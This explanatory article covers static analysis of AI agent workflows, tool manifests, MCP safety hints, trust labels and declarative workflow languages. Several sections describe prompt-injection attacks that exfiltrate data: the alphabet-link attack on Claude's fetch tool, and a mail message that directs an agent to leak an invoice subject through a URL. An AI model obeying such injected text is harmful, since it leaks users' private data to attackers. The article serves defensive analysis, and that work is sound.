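# Static analysis of AI agent workflows: typed tools, declarative workflow languages and signed manifests

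## What can be known about an AI agent's actions before it runs?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, often over many steps. A tool is a program that does something such as read mail or post a message. Static analysis means examining a program without running it. Compilers have used it since the early 1960s to produce faster code, and programmers later used it to find bugs. Researchers now apply it to agents to find out, before the agent runs, what a set of tools and steps could do to someone's data.

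An agent might be asked to read a web page, summarise it, and post the summary to a team's chat channel. A language model on its own can only write the summary. Without tools, as Granados (2026) describes it for the Agentic AI Foundation, the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out. Two tools, here called `fetch_page` and `post_message`, let the model do the other two steps. The model writes a tool's name and arguments, an ordinary program around the model makes the call, and the result is added to the text that the model reads next.

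Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for servers to offer tools to AI applications. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, and the company's own directory listed over 950 servers. An application can request a list of a server's tools. Each entry has a name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema that sets out the arguments and their types; an output schema and safety hints are optional. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself. It also allows the list to change, so an earlier analysis of a server's tools may no longer hold.

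### Fixed workflows and free loops

A workflow is the arrangement of model calls, tool calls, branches and loops that carries out a task. How much an analyst can learn from it before it runs depends mostly on whether a developer or the model chooses that arrangement. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves "workflow" for systems in which models and tools run through "predefined code paths", and uses "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps and tool use.

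In the fixed version of the summary task, a developer writes three steps: call `fetch_page`, give the text to the model with an instruction to summarise it, and pass the result to `post_message`. The model fills in one value, the summary. The source code lists every tool call in order and shows where each argument comes from.

In a free-form agent, the developer writes a loop that gives the model the task and a list of tools, runs whatever call the model names, adds the result to the model's input, and repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit. This loop looks much the same for every task and doesn't specify the order of the calls. An analyst can still examine the tool list, the prompt, the permissions, the step limit and perhaps the tools' source code. These are enough to establish a crude bound, since the model cannot call an unlisted tool if the loop runs only listed ones. Otherwise,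 the analyst must assume that any tool may follow any other, and that anything the model has read may appear in any later tool argument.

Many real systems fix some decisions in code and leave others to the model. A routing workflow sends each input down one of several prepared branches, so the code contains every branch and leaves only the choice open. In what Anthropic calls the orchestrator-workers pattern, a central model decides the subtasks during the run, so nobody could list them from the code. Because Anthropic classes both patterns as workflows, checking which decisions the code leaves to the model is a better guide to what can be known before a run than the pattern's name.

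Barke and Murali (2026) argue in *Agents as Software* that an agent's "program" is spread across its prompts, tools, memories, policies and the code that connects them, and that static analysis should cover all of these. In one of their examples, a prompt tells the agent to issue refunds, but none of the available tools shows whether the returned item has arrived. Each is harmless by itself, so a reviewer has to read the prompt and the tool definitions together to find the gap. They also note that an agent may rewrite its own memory, plans or instructions, or write new code, while it works, which ordinary software mostly does not do. An analysis of the initial files therefore covers only the behavior those files determine.

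Agents still contain plenty of conventional code that can be analyzed. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) presents a collection of 67 real agent repositories with 37,542 source files. It opens with three agent tools that contain the same command-execution operation but are not equally dangerous, because the danger also depends on where the command comes from and what guards precede the operation. Some such questions require a judgment about meaning, which a language model can supply. *ACaM* (2026), an analyzer that reads an agent's source before deployment, uses conventional analysis to trace all data flows because language models tend to lose intermediate steps in long chains. It uses the model only to fill in what the code leaves open, and the model's output cannot weaken facts established by the conventional analysis.

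### Testing, monitoring and static analysis

A developer who tries the summary task on two hundred web pages and reads the posts learns only what happens with those pages. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) quotes, at its start, Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

A run-time monitor watches the actual run and can stop a call before it takes effect. Barke and Murali describe one that blocks a refund because the order record, fetched two steps earlier, is still marked "not shipped". The monitor's main advantage is that it can use values like this, which no one could have known before the run. But it can check only the current run, up to the current step. People therefore discover a badly designed workflow only when a customer's task fails halfway, perhaps after the agent has sent something that nobody can take back.

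Static analysis can cover all runs at once, and it pays for this in precision. Five lines are enough to show how:

```
1  page = fetch_page(url)
2  text = first_characters(500, summarise(page))
3  if length(text) > 4000:
4      text = read_file("private_notes.txt")
5  post_message("#news", text)
```

A person can see that the private notes cannot reach the channel, because line 2 cuts the text to 500 characters and the condition in line 3 never holds. A simple analyzer does not work out lengths, so it treats both outcomes of line 3 as possible, finds that `text` may contain the notes by line 5, and prints a warning. It uses an over-approximation of the program, which is a description that includes everything that can happen and perhaps things that cannot. The warning is a false alarm because the workflow does not have the reported fault.

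With 5,000 in place of 500, the analyzer prints the same warning, which is now correct because a long enough summary sends the notes to the channel. Tests on two hundred pages with short summaries would not have revealed this.

An analysis is sound if, under its stated assumptions, it misses no violation of the property it checks. The simple analyzer is sound for this program, assuming that `fetch_page` and `summarise` do not themselves open the notes. An analyzer that skipped line 4 because the branch looked unlikely would raise fewer false alarms but would be unsound. A program that warns about every workflow is sound but useless, so the engineering problem is to reduce false alarms without missing real faults. Møller and Schwartzbach note that modern analyzers for real programming languages often give up some soundness for precision and speed. They also warn that people use the word differently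 for testing tools, calling a tool sound if every error it reports is genuine, even if it misses others.

A sound result also covers only the property that was checked. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) surveys analyzers that check agents' workflow structure, tool effects, sandboxing or privacy leaks, and finds none that specifically checks whether a loop can repeat a costly action without an effective limit. A workflow could pass all of those checks and still run up a very large bill.

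### Why analyzers answer "may" and not "will"

A better analyzer could track lengths and avoid the false alarm above, but no sound analyzer can avoid every false alarm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that applies to any question about what a program does, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. It implies that no procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program in an ordinary general-purpose language.

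The same example shows why. If line 3 instead runs some other program P, which touches neither the notes nor the channel, and lines 4 and 5 run after P finishes, then the notes reach the channel if and only if P finishes. An analyzer that was always right about whether the notes reach the channel could therefore determine whether any program P ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that. Even short conditions can be hard to decide in practice. Møller and Schwartzbach give a short program that tests whether the cubes of three whole numbers add up to 42. Whether such numbers exist was an open question from 1954 until 2019, when a search that took over a million hours of computing found a solution.

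Rice's theorem rules out an analyzer that always gives a correct yes or no. Sound analyzers do exist if they are allowed to answer "maybe", and many are useful on realistic programs. The theorem also concerns languages that can express any computation, so it does not rule out an always-correct analyzer for a workflow language deliberately designed to express less.

Agents add a second obstacle, unrelated to Rice's theorem. Whether a given text will appear in the channel depends on a web page that its owner can change after the analysis and on a model whose output varies between runs. The page's later content and the model's output don't exist yet when the analyzer runs. Even for the three-step summary task, the analyzer can often determine whether the text may appear, but not whether it will.

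Of the two possible results, "no run can do this" is much stronger, because it is a guarantee as long as the assumptions behind it hold. "Some run may do this" is a reason to look more closely. According to Barke and Murali, such a warning means that the configuration permits a bad execution, not that one has occurred.

### Prompt injection and the three conditions for data theft

The web page matters so much because a language model receives everything as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from sentences in the data. Prompt injection is text that someone places in the data and the model follows as an instruction. Willison, who coined the term, gives almost exactly the task above as an example in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). A user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page claims that the user wants private data mailed to a certain address.

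The harm the sentence can do depends on the workflow around the model. In the fixed version, it can spoil the summary and might put a false claim or a malicious link in front of the whole team. It cannot make the system read anyone's mail, because no step reads mail. In the free loop, it might lead the model to fetch other addresses or post as often as the step limit allows. If someone then adds a mail-reading tool to the loop for an unrelated purpose, the same sentence can lead the model to open the mail and post it, although neither of the original tools has changed.

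Willison names three conditions that together permit data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. One tool may meet more than one of them. A tool that reads mail meets the first two, because mail is private and strangers can send it. `fetch_page` meets the last two, because it brings in untrusted text and the address it requests can carry stolen data to the site's owner.

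Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a case from July 2026 that illustrates this last point. Anthropic had limited the page-fetching tool in its Claude chat application to addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared as links in pages already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for every letter of the alphabet and a notice telling AI assistants to find their user's profile by following the letters one at a time. The model spelled out the user's name in its requests, and the attack also obtained the user's home city and employer. The private data came from the application's memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic fixed the problem by removing the tool's permission to follow links from fetched pages. Each rule had looked reasonable, but the combination of memory, fetching and links caused the leak.

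The risk therefore depends on the composition, meaning the tools and steps used together and the paths by which data can pass between them. In a post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) write that a tool for searching mail is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, and that risk is a property of the whole session because users routinely mix tools from several servers. A reviewer who inspects each server separately could approve them all and still end up with a system that leaks data.

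These conditions establish that theft is possible but not how often it succeeds, and the rate can be low. Willison reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in mid-2026, with 72 injection scenarios against the coding agent Claude Code in its automatic approval mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested. This is good evidence about those models and scenarios, but it has the limits of any test. Willison's doubt concerns an attack that looks like routine work, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download a second, malicious package before running the tests. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, introduced in June 2026, instead restricts outgoing network requests by fixed rules, so there are fewer ways to send out stolen data even when an injection succeeds. Static analysis is closer to this approach because it checks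 whether the three conditions are present and connected, regardless of how well the model resists injection.

Destroying data requires fewer conditions than stealing it. An agent can do it if it reads untrusted content and has a tool that deletes files. Sometimes a mistake by the model is enough, even without untrusted content.

### What a check before the run needs

Checking the summary task requires knowing that `fetch_page` returns text written by strangers and contacts whatever host its argument names, and that `post_message` sends its text to other people. A tool's publisher can declare such facts in a manifest, a machine-readable record of what the tool accepts, returns and may do. The most important entries here are the network surface, which is the set of hosts the tool may contact, and the effect class, which is the kind of change or contact it may cause, such as reading, writing,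 deleting or sending data outside. In MCP, schemas cover only a tool's inputs and outputs, and safety hints are optional.

The workflow has to be in a form that shows the order of the calls and the origin of each argument. Otherwise, the analyzer can only give the crude bound for free loops. Someone must also write a policy that defines which effects and data flows are allowed. This can't be derived from the code, because the same action, such as posting the contents of a mailbox to a channel, can be a leak in one company and the purpose of a support team's workflow in another.

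Given all three, the analyzer can work out which flows are possible and report those that break the policy. The result is reliable only if the manifest is accurate. If `fetch_page` also uploads the notes file and its manifest omits this, the analyzer will pass a workflow that leaks, even though the analysis itself contains no error. The MCP maintainers warn that a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. Anyone who relies on the check therefore needs grounds for believing the manifest. They may know the publisher and be able to confirm that it issued the manifest, compare the manifest with the tool's code, or run the tool in a sandbox, which blocks forbidden effects while the program runs.

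## What should a tool declare about itself?

Each field in a manifest should provide information that an analyzer would otherwise have to replace with a worst-case assumption. Five fields provide most of this information: the input type, the output type, the network surface, the effect class, and labels on the output. A label is a mark on data, such as "private" or "untrusted", that an analyzer tracks as the data moves. The manifests below describe `fetch_page` and `post_message` from the summary task, and two tools a developer might add to the same agent. The notation is illustrative because MCP has no standard field for hosts or for labels of this kind.

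```
read_mail
  input    query: text
  output   list of messages (sender: address, subject: text, body: text)
  network  mail.example.com
  effect   read
  labels   private, untrusted

fetch_page
  input    url: web address
  output   page: text
  network  any host (the one named in url)
  effect   read
  labels   untrusted

save_file
  input    name: file name inside notes/, content: text
  output   saved: yes or no
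  network  none
  effect   write, delete
  labels   none

post_message
  input    channel: "#news" or "#support", text: text
  output   message_id: whole number
  network  chat.example.com
  effect   send
  labels   none
```

`save_file` has the effect "delete" as well as "write" because it replaces any existing file with the same name. If its publisher changed it to reject names already in use, "write" would be enough.

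### The question behind each field

Input types let an analyzer check whether the result of one step fits the argument of the next. A workflow that passes the whole list of messages from `read_mail` to the `text` argument of `post_message` contains a type error that the analyzer can report before the agent reads any mail. Types also limit how much information an argument can carry. The `text` argument can hold an entire mailbox, while an argument that selects one of two channels carries at most one bit. Repeated calls can carry more, up to n × log₂ k bits for n calls with k possible values each. In Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, for example, each request chose one of 26 links and so carried about 4.7 bits.

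The output type lets the analyzer judge whether a result could contain an instruction. The number that `post_message` returns may be wrong, but it can't contain an instruction. The Model Context Protocol specification gives the example of a weather tool that returns the temperature and humidity as numbers and the conditions as text. A workflow that passes on only the temperature can't pass on injected text, provided that the receiving program rejects anything that isn't a number. Without an output type, the analyzer has to treat the whole result as text. Types don't capture meaning, though. In that example, only the prose description specifies Celsius, so a type check would accept a workflow that passes the temperature to a tool expecting Fahrenheit.

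The network surface determines where the tools can send data. If they can contact only `mail.example.com` and `chat.example.com`, an injected instruction cannot make them send the mail directly to an attacker's server. Without this field, the analyzer has to assume that even `save_file` may upload what it saves. The field covers only the tool's own connections. Some chat services fetch any link in a message to show a preview, and the manifest of `post_message` would not include those requests because the service makes them.

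Many tools run on their publisher's machines. Every argument is sent to the publisher's server, so the tool's network surface includes at least that server. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) counted 24,135 servers in the official MCP registry on 22 August 2026. Of these, 49.7% were available only remotely, up from 42.6% on 14 July, though Afsar cautions that two counts do not establish a trend. Users of a remote server can't see which other hosts it contacts, so they have to trust the publisher for that part of the declaration.

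The effect class shows whether a workflow can change or destroy anything, and which steps might need a person's approval. Without it, an analyzer has to assume that `fetch_page` may delete files. A rule such as "ask before any deletion" would then interrupt every step, and people would probably soon approve everything without reading it.

A tool's outputs need labels because types cannot distinguish the body of a private email from the text of a public page. The label "private" lets an analyzer check whether confidential data can leave, and the label "untrusted" lets it check whether a stranger's words can influence a harmful call. Email needs both labels, while a company's salary table may need only "private". The publisher cannot always know which labels apply, since the same file-reading tool may return medical records in one installation and published manuals in another, so the person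 who installs a tool should be able to change its labels. If a tool has no labels, a sound analyzer has to treat all its output as both private and untrusted, and it then gives the same warning for a workflow that posts the weather as for one that posts somebody's email.

### A read-only tool that leaks

Suppose an agent has only `read_mail` and `fetch_page`, and the user asks for a summary of the day's mail. One message tells AI assistants to open `https://collector.example/?m=` followed by the subject line of the latest invoice. If the model follows this instruction, `fetch_page` requests an address such as `https://collector.example/?m=Invoice+for+clinic+visit`. The owner of `collector.example` can then read the subject line in the server's request log, even if the server returns an empty page.

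Neither tool changed, deleted or posted anything, so "read" is a fair effect class for both, and a check that approves every workflow of read tools only would approve this one. The other fields show that the output of `read_mail` is private, that the `url` argument can contain almost any text, and that the request goes to the host in that URL. From these, the analyzer can find the leak, a path from private mail to an arbitrary host. The `query` argument of `read_mail` also travels over the network, but only to `mail.example.com`, which already stores the mail.

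The effect class should probably describe what the tool is meant to do, and the network surface should describe how far data can travel. Counting every outgoing request as "send" would avoid the problem, but it would make every remote tool a sending tool, including `read_mail`. The class would then no longer separate posting to a channel from looking up the weather.

Data can also leave through a read-only tool's result. Chrome for Developers (2026) warns about this in its guidance on WebMCP, a browser interface that lets websites offer tools to agents. A site may let other sites use its tools, and a tool that lists a user's favorite products reveals them to any site that calls it.

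### What MCP lets a publisher declare

MCP covers input and output types fairly well, using JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of data. The June 2025 revision added structured output (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July 2026 revision extended input and output schemas to the full vocabulary of the current JSON Schema version (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026), so a publisher can now express alternatives such as "either a customer number or a mail address".

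If a tool has an output schema, the server must return structured results that fit it, but the specification only recommends that the client check them. If the client skips the check, a field declared as a number may contain something else. The result can also contain ordinary text alongside the structured data. In a roadmap updated on 16 November, Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that allowing both forms has confused developers and led to diverging implementations, and plans a redesign. Until then, an analyzer must take into account which form an application shows the model.

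For effects, MCP has four optional yes/no hints. `readOnlyHint` means that the tool changes nothing. For a tool that does make changes, `destructiveHint` means that they may destroy something rather than only add to it, and `idempotentHint` means that a repeated call with the same arguments has no further effect. `openWorldHint` means that the tool deals with outside parties, such as the web, rather than a closed set of data. The four sample tools might carry these values:

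| Tool | readOnlyHint | destructiveHint | idempotentHint | openWorldHint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | true | – | – | true |
| `fetch_page` | true | – | – | true |
| `save_file` | false | true | true | false |
| `post_message` | false | false | false | true |
| Default if the hint is missing | false | true | false | true |

`read_mail` and `fetch_page` have identical hints, although `read_mail` supplies the private data and `fetch_page` can send it anywhere. An analyzer using only this table could not flag the invoice leak without also flagging two harmless web searches. This is partly because `openWorldHint` covers both receiving text from strangers and sending data to them. Its meaning also depends on the installation. The Model Context Protocol maintainers note that "external" may mean outside the company network or merely outside the local machine. A company that runs its own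 mail server might reasonably set the hint to false for `read_mail`, and an analyzer would then miss that strangers write some of the mail.

### Hints and contracts

The cautious defaults in the last row of the table describe a tool that may change and destroy things, is unsafe to repeat, and deals with the outside world. The hints were disputed before they entered the specification in March 2025. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what they could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The developers decided to call every annotation a hint, require clients to distrust hints unless they have reason to trust the server, and let each client decide how much weight to give them.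 The documentation of MCP's C# software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's position and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

The defaults support Hosmer. Each one already assumes the worst, so a hint adds information only when it is reassuring: the tool is read-only, its changes are not destructive, it is safe to repeat, or its domain is closed. A malicious publisher would make these same claims, so a client that honors the defaults gets no information it can safely use from an untrusted server's hints. It can still use hints from a trusted server, for example to skip a confirmation before a harmless lookup or to retry a failed call.

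The maintainers also distinguish a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which something enforces. In their view, a declaration that is useful only if true is a contract and belongs in the authorization system, the transport or the runtime. The manifests in this section are contracts, because one false declaration can invalidate the result "no run can do this". A signature can show who issued a declaration, but not whether it is true.

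Some of the five fields are easy to turn into contracts. A firewall can block every host that the manifest of `post_message` doesn't list, a client can reject results that don't match the output type, and a sandbox can confine `save_file` to one folder. Labels are much harder, because a firewall cannot determine whether a paragraph is confidential or who wrote it. A cautious user can avoid relying on the publisher by labelling every output both private and untrusted, but this causes many false alarms.

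### The proposals for trust and sensitivity labels

Several developers have proposed adding such labels to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose maintainers listed five open proposals in March 2026. The closest to the labels used here is number 1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", which people at GitHub and OpenAI wrote after running into gaps in production. Sam Morrow of GitHub summarized it in November 2025 in a note on the related proposal *SEP-1862*. Number 1913 would let a server mark results as sensitive, private, from an open source or possibly malicious, and record where they came from. Rules would keep these marks on the data as it moves through a session. A search tool could also label each result separately.

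Labels on individual results are more precise than labels on a tool. `read_mail` could label a newsletter as untrusted but not private, whereas its manifest has to cover the most private and least trusted messages in the mailbox. But a result has no label until the tool has run, so a runtime monitor can use these labels, while a static analyzer still needs a declaration for the whole tool.

None of this had become part of MCP as of early December 2026. MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April, set up a group to study the proposals and limited it to making recommendations. The charter listed number 1913 and three others as drafts. The July revision left the four hints unchanged. MCP's index of accepted and final proposals, with entries up to October, contains none of those on the group's list. The November roadmap targets 30 March 2027 for the next specification release, and its priorities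 do not include trust or sensitivity labels. It mentions annotations for a piece of content's intended audience and priority, but only in an open question about whether they are useful enough to keep.

The older proposals remain valid, but the Model Context Protocol project now requires each to find a sponsor among the working groups or core maintainers before its next formal review. The project also warns that proposals outside the priority areas will wait longer and need a stronger justification. The older proposals could be adopted before the end of 2027, since the project plans another release that September, but nothing in the roadmap suggests they will be.

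Weak demand from client developers may be part of the reason. The maintainers say that developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, while companies want a richer vocabulary than MCP offers. As of March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by their hints, and about 17% of users had turned on the nearest equivalent, GitHub's read-only mode. Maintainer Jonathan Hefner objected to an early draft of another proposal because it was unclear what a client would do differently. With the labels discussed here, a client could refuse a workflow in which private output reaches an open-ended network argument.

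A company that runs both the servers and the agents can already add its own declarations to its tools. MCP tools have a general-purpose `_meta` field, where a publisher can put entries under its own name, such as `com.example/network`. The company's analyzer can read these entries, though ordinary MCP clients will ignore them.

WebMCP already has a label for one of the two cases. Its `untrustedContentHint` marks output that may contain material from users or third parties (Chromium, 2026). The Chrome for Developers guidance also recommends a hint for consequential actions such as transferring money, but includes none for private data. Unlike MCP's four hints, `untrustedContentHint` adds information when it signals a risk, so an agent can act on it even if it doesn't trust the site. But a missing hint is dangerous, because the agent can't tell whether the site forgot it or had nothing to warn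 about.

### How many tools carry hints

Afsar also measured how much publishers use the existing hints. Afsar randomly selected 400 servers from 7,258 that run on the user's own computer, and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Only 195 started. Of the rest, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were no longer available.

The working servers offered 2,766 tools, and none had a fatal schema violation, such as a missing schema or an invalid type. But 1,626 tools, or 58.8%, had no hints. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. Partly annotated servers may still exist, but Afsar puts the upper bound on their share at about 1.5%. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, only 41.5% of tools lacked hints, so earlier figures from such sets probably understate how often hints are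 missing.

For the 122 servers without hints, an analyzer that follows the defaults must assume that every tool may be destructive and may interact with external entities. Almost any workflow that uses one of these servers will produce a warning. The all-or-nothing pattern also raises doubts about how carefully developers chose the hints that do exist. They may have judged each tool separately or copied a template. We can't tell which from the sample, because Afsar counted hints without checking whether they were true. The sample also leaves out remote servers, which make up about half of the registry.

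A valid schema can still misdescribe the tool. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined the prose descriptions of 10,831 MCP servers and found wrong parameter meanings in 3,449 and missing descriptions of return values in 3,093. They also found that when several servers did the same job, models chose the one whose description met the researchers' quality standard 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. Better descriptions may help a model pick the right tool, but this preference rewards publishers for attracting calls, and they gain little from disclosing that a tool sends data to a third party. An analyzer should not have to rely on these descriptions to determine which hosts a tool contacts or what effects it has.

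### Permission files for websites

An agent that uses a website through a browser clicks buttons and fills in forms that no tool publisher has described in a manifest. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the site's owner publish a file called `agent-permissions.json`, which sets out what agents may do on the site. The file resembles a policy more than a declaration of what a tool does.

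Each resource rule in the file allows or forbids an action, such as clicking or submitting a form, on specified page elements. A rule can also carry a condition. In the researchers' examples, an agent may click the "Post" button at most ten times an hour and must get a person's confirmation before following any link. The five manifest fields above can't express such conditions, which would also be useful for `post_message`. The owner can also write guidelines in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users, and point agents to an MCP server or another programming interface that they should use instead.

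Marro and colleagues built a software library that lets the program controlling the browser check each action against the resource rules and block a forbidden click before it reaches the page. The guidelines, however, go into the model's prompt, where nothing guarantees that the model will follow them. A malicious site could also use the guidelines for prompt injection, so the researchers advise agent developers to treat the file as untrusted input.

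The scheme is voluntary, so it restrains only agents whose developers choose to cooperate. It is modeled on `robots.txt`, a file that site owners have used since 1994 to tell web crawlers which pages to avoid. The major search engines have consistently followed it, but programs that collect as much data as possible often ignore it. Marro and colleagues accept this limit and expect site owners to focus on blocking agents that break the rules rather than blocking all agents.

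## How does a restricted workflow language make checking possible?

Manifests describe tools one at a time. An analyzer must also find out which tools a workflow calls, in what order and with what data. How hard this is depends on the language the workflow is written in. The following Python function fetches a page, has a model summarise it and rewrite the summary until it is clear, and then lets the model choose between posting the result and saving it. The helper `choose_tool` prompts the model for a tool's name and arguments.

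```python
1  import helpers
2
3  def digest(url):
4      page = helpers.clean(call_tool("fetch_page", {"url": url}))
5      helpers.summary = model("Summarise this page.", page)
6      while model("Is this clear? Answer yes or no.", helpers.summary) != "yes":
7          helpers.summary = model("Rewrite this more clearly.", helpers.summary)
8      choice = choose_tool("Post this to #news or save it?", helpers.summary)
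9      call_tool(choice.name, choice.arguments)
```

A declarative file lists the steps as data, and a separate program reads the list and carries it out. The same workflow might look like this, again in an illustrative notation:

```
input: url (web address)
steps:
  page    = fetch_page(url)
  summary = model("Summarise this page.", page)
  repeat at most 3 times:
    clear = model("Is this clear?", summary), one of: yes, no
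    if clear is yes: stop repeating
    summary = model("Rewrite this more clearly.", summary)
  choice  = model("Post this to #news or save it?", summary), one of: post, save
  if choice is post: post_message("#news", summary)
  if choice is save: save_file("page.txt", summary)
```

The declarative file is easier to check than Python because its language cannot express the constructs that make analysis difficult. A programmer could write Python in the same restricted style, but an analyzer would then have to establish that nothing elsewhere in the program departs from it, and Python allows almost any part of a program to change any other.

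### Four restrictions

Line 9 of the Python version calls whatever tool the model named. If an injected sentence in the page leads the model to answer `read_mail`, the function reads the mail, so an analyzer has to assume that any tool `call_tool` can reach may run there. The declarative language doesn't allow computed tool names, so an analyzer can determine that this workflow can call only `fetch_page`, `post_message` and `save_file`. The model still chooses, but only between two calls that the developer wrote in advance.

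The loop in line 6 ends only when the model outputs exactly "yes", so a model that always outputs "Yes." will keep it running indefinitely. If every loop has a fixed limit, an analyzer can determine whether the workflow stops and how many calls it can make. Here the worst case is eight model calls (one summary, three checks, three rewrites and one choice) and two tool calls. The workflow still stops only if each call eventually returns.

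Hidden shared state makes it hard to tell where data came from. Any other part of the Python program can write to `helpers.summary`, so a function that handles email might store a message there just before line 8 runs. In the workflow file, only the listed steps can set `summary`. An analyzer can therefore trace `summary` back through the model calls to `page` and label `summary` "untrusted" but not "private".

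Arbitrary code is the hardest of the four to deal with. `helpers.clean` may only strip formatting from the page, or it may send a copy of the page somewhere, and finding out means analyzing `helpers` and everything it imports. The workflow file can contain only model calls and tools with manifests, so an analyzer can find the workflow's possible effects and hosts by combining the entries in those manifests and adding the model provider's server if the model runs remotely. The tools can still contain arbitrary code, so the result depends on whether their manifests are accurate.

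Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a language this limited. The model can trigger up to three rewrites and then select one of two endings, so the workflow has exactly eight possible sequences of steps, which a program can list. Assuming any permitted model answer is possible, the program can determine exactly whether a workflow can delete a file, with no false alarms. This one can, because `save_file` may replace an older `page.txt`. A condition such as `length(text) > 4000` would bring back false alarms unless the analyzer also reasoned about lengths.

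The restrictions make this workflow less flexible, because it can't follow a promising link or use a tool that the developer didn't foresee. The developer has to prepare a branch for every case, or have the model write a new file for each task and check that file before running it.

### λ_A, a formal language for agents

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, makes the idea precise with a calculus, a language small enough that one can prove statements about every program in it. It extends the lambda calculus, a language from the 1930s in which every program is built from functions, with constructs for agents. Four of them are enough for the summary workflow:

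| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| lam p θ | call a model with prompt p and settings θ |
| tool[f] | call the external function f |
| fixₙ e | repeat the body e for at most n rounds |
| case e of {l₁ ⇒ e₁, …} | take the branch whose label e returns |

The sign » passes the output of one step to the next. Leaving out fixed arguments such as the channel, the workflow becomes:

```
tool[fetch_page] » lam "Summarise this page." θ » fix₃ revise
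  » case choose of { post ⇒ tool[post_message], save ⇒ tool[save_file] }
```

Every step has a type. A model call has the type Str → Str, which means that it takes a string of text and returns one. The rule for composition, with τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ standing for any types, is:

*If e₁ has type τ₁ → τ₂ and e₂ has type τ₂ → τ₃, then e₁ » e₂ has type τ₁ → τ₃.*

The output type of each step must match the input type of the next. A checker verifies this without running any of the steps. For example, it would reject a workflow where a step that returns a pair of texts comes before a step that expects a single text.

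Two rules define the loop. In both, v is the current value, here the latest summary:

- fix₀ e v → v
- fixₙ e v → e (fixₙ₋₁ e) v, for n > 0

The body receives v and a function for continuing, which is the same loop with one round fewer. `revise` checks whether the summary is clear. If so, it returns the summary; otherwise, it rewrites the summary and continues. After three rewrites, only fix₀ is left, which returns its input unchanged.

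Liu's termination theorem states that, for every n, e and v, fixₙ e v ends after at most n rounds, as long as each model call and tool call ends. The proof is by induction on n, since fix₀ needs no rounds and fixₙ needs at most one more round than fixₙ₋₁.

That last step assumes that the body continues at most once per round, but the typing rules also allow a body that continues twice. Such a loop can take 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2ⁿ − 1 rounds, or 1,048,575 for n = 20. It still ends, but at an impractical cost. Ordinary agent loops continue once, so the theorem's figure holds for them, and a checker could confirm this by inspecting the body. The proviso about calls matters more in practice. Liu checked the proofs with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the Coq version treats model and tool calls as functions that always return. Liu notes that real services have timeouts and rate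 limits.

### What type safety leaves open

Liu also proves type safety, meaning that a well-typed λ_A program either produces a value of its declared type or stops with a defined error because a value failed an explicit check. This guarantee is limited because the declared type of every model output is Str. The theorem therefore holds even if the model writes a false summary or an injected instruction.

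Tools in λ_A also take and return strings. `read_mail` » `post_message` therefore has the valid type Str → Str, and the type checker accepts a workflow that posts somebody's mail to a channel. For the checker to reject it, the types would have to carry labels such as "private". Liu sketches an extension that records effects as well as types, but it gives every tool the same effect, `io`. The checker still couldn't distinguish reading mail from posting a message unless someone divided `io` into effect classes.

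The typing rule for `case` requires one of a fixed set of labels, but a model returns text, so `choose` has to convert the text into a label and handle answers that match none, such as "perhaps". Liu's checking tool warns when a configuration that routes requests by the model's answer has no default branch, because an unexpected answer would then cause an error during the run.

### The cost of twenty steps

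A loop with a limit should also have a maximum cost. By Liu's theorem, this maximum is n × c, where n is the number of steps and c is the cost of the most expensive call. In Liu's example, an agent with 20 steps and a model that costs $0.01 per call can spend at most $0.20.

The proof assumes one paid call per step. But in a typical step the model picks a tool and then the tool runs, so the step can cost the sum of the two. If the model and the tool each cost $0.01 per call, 20 steps can cost 20 × ($0.01 + $0.01) = $0.40, which is twice the theorem's limit. If the tool costs $0.05 instead, the theorem gives $1.00, but the real maximum is $1.20. The correct limit for such a loop is n × (c_model + c_tool), where c_tool is the cost of the most expensive tool, and it equals the theorem's limit only if either the model call or the tool call is free.

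Liu's test of the theorem allows two calls per step. This gives a maximum of 40 calls for a research agent limited to 20 steps, and the agent made 15. The accompanying text also mentions a maximum of $0.40 per run. So the error is in the statement of the theorem and is easy to fix.

A second difficulty is that c is rarely constant. Providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and an agent's loop adds each result to the input for the next call. If the input starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with every step, the 20 model calls use 210,000 input tokens in total, while a budget based on the first call would allow for 20,000. A usable cost limit therefore needs a cap on input length as well as on the number of steps.

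### When the file is only part of the program

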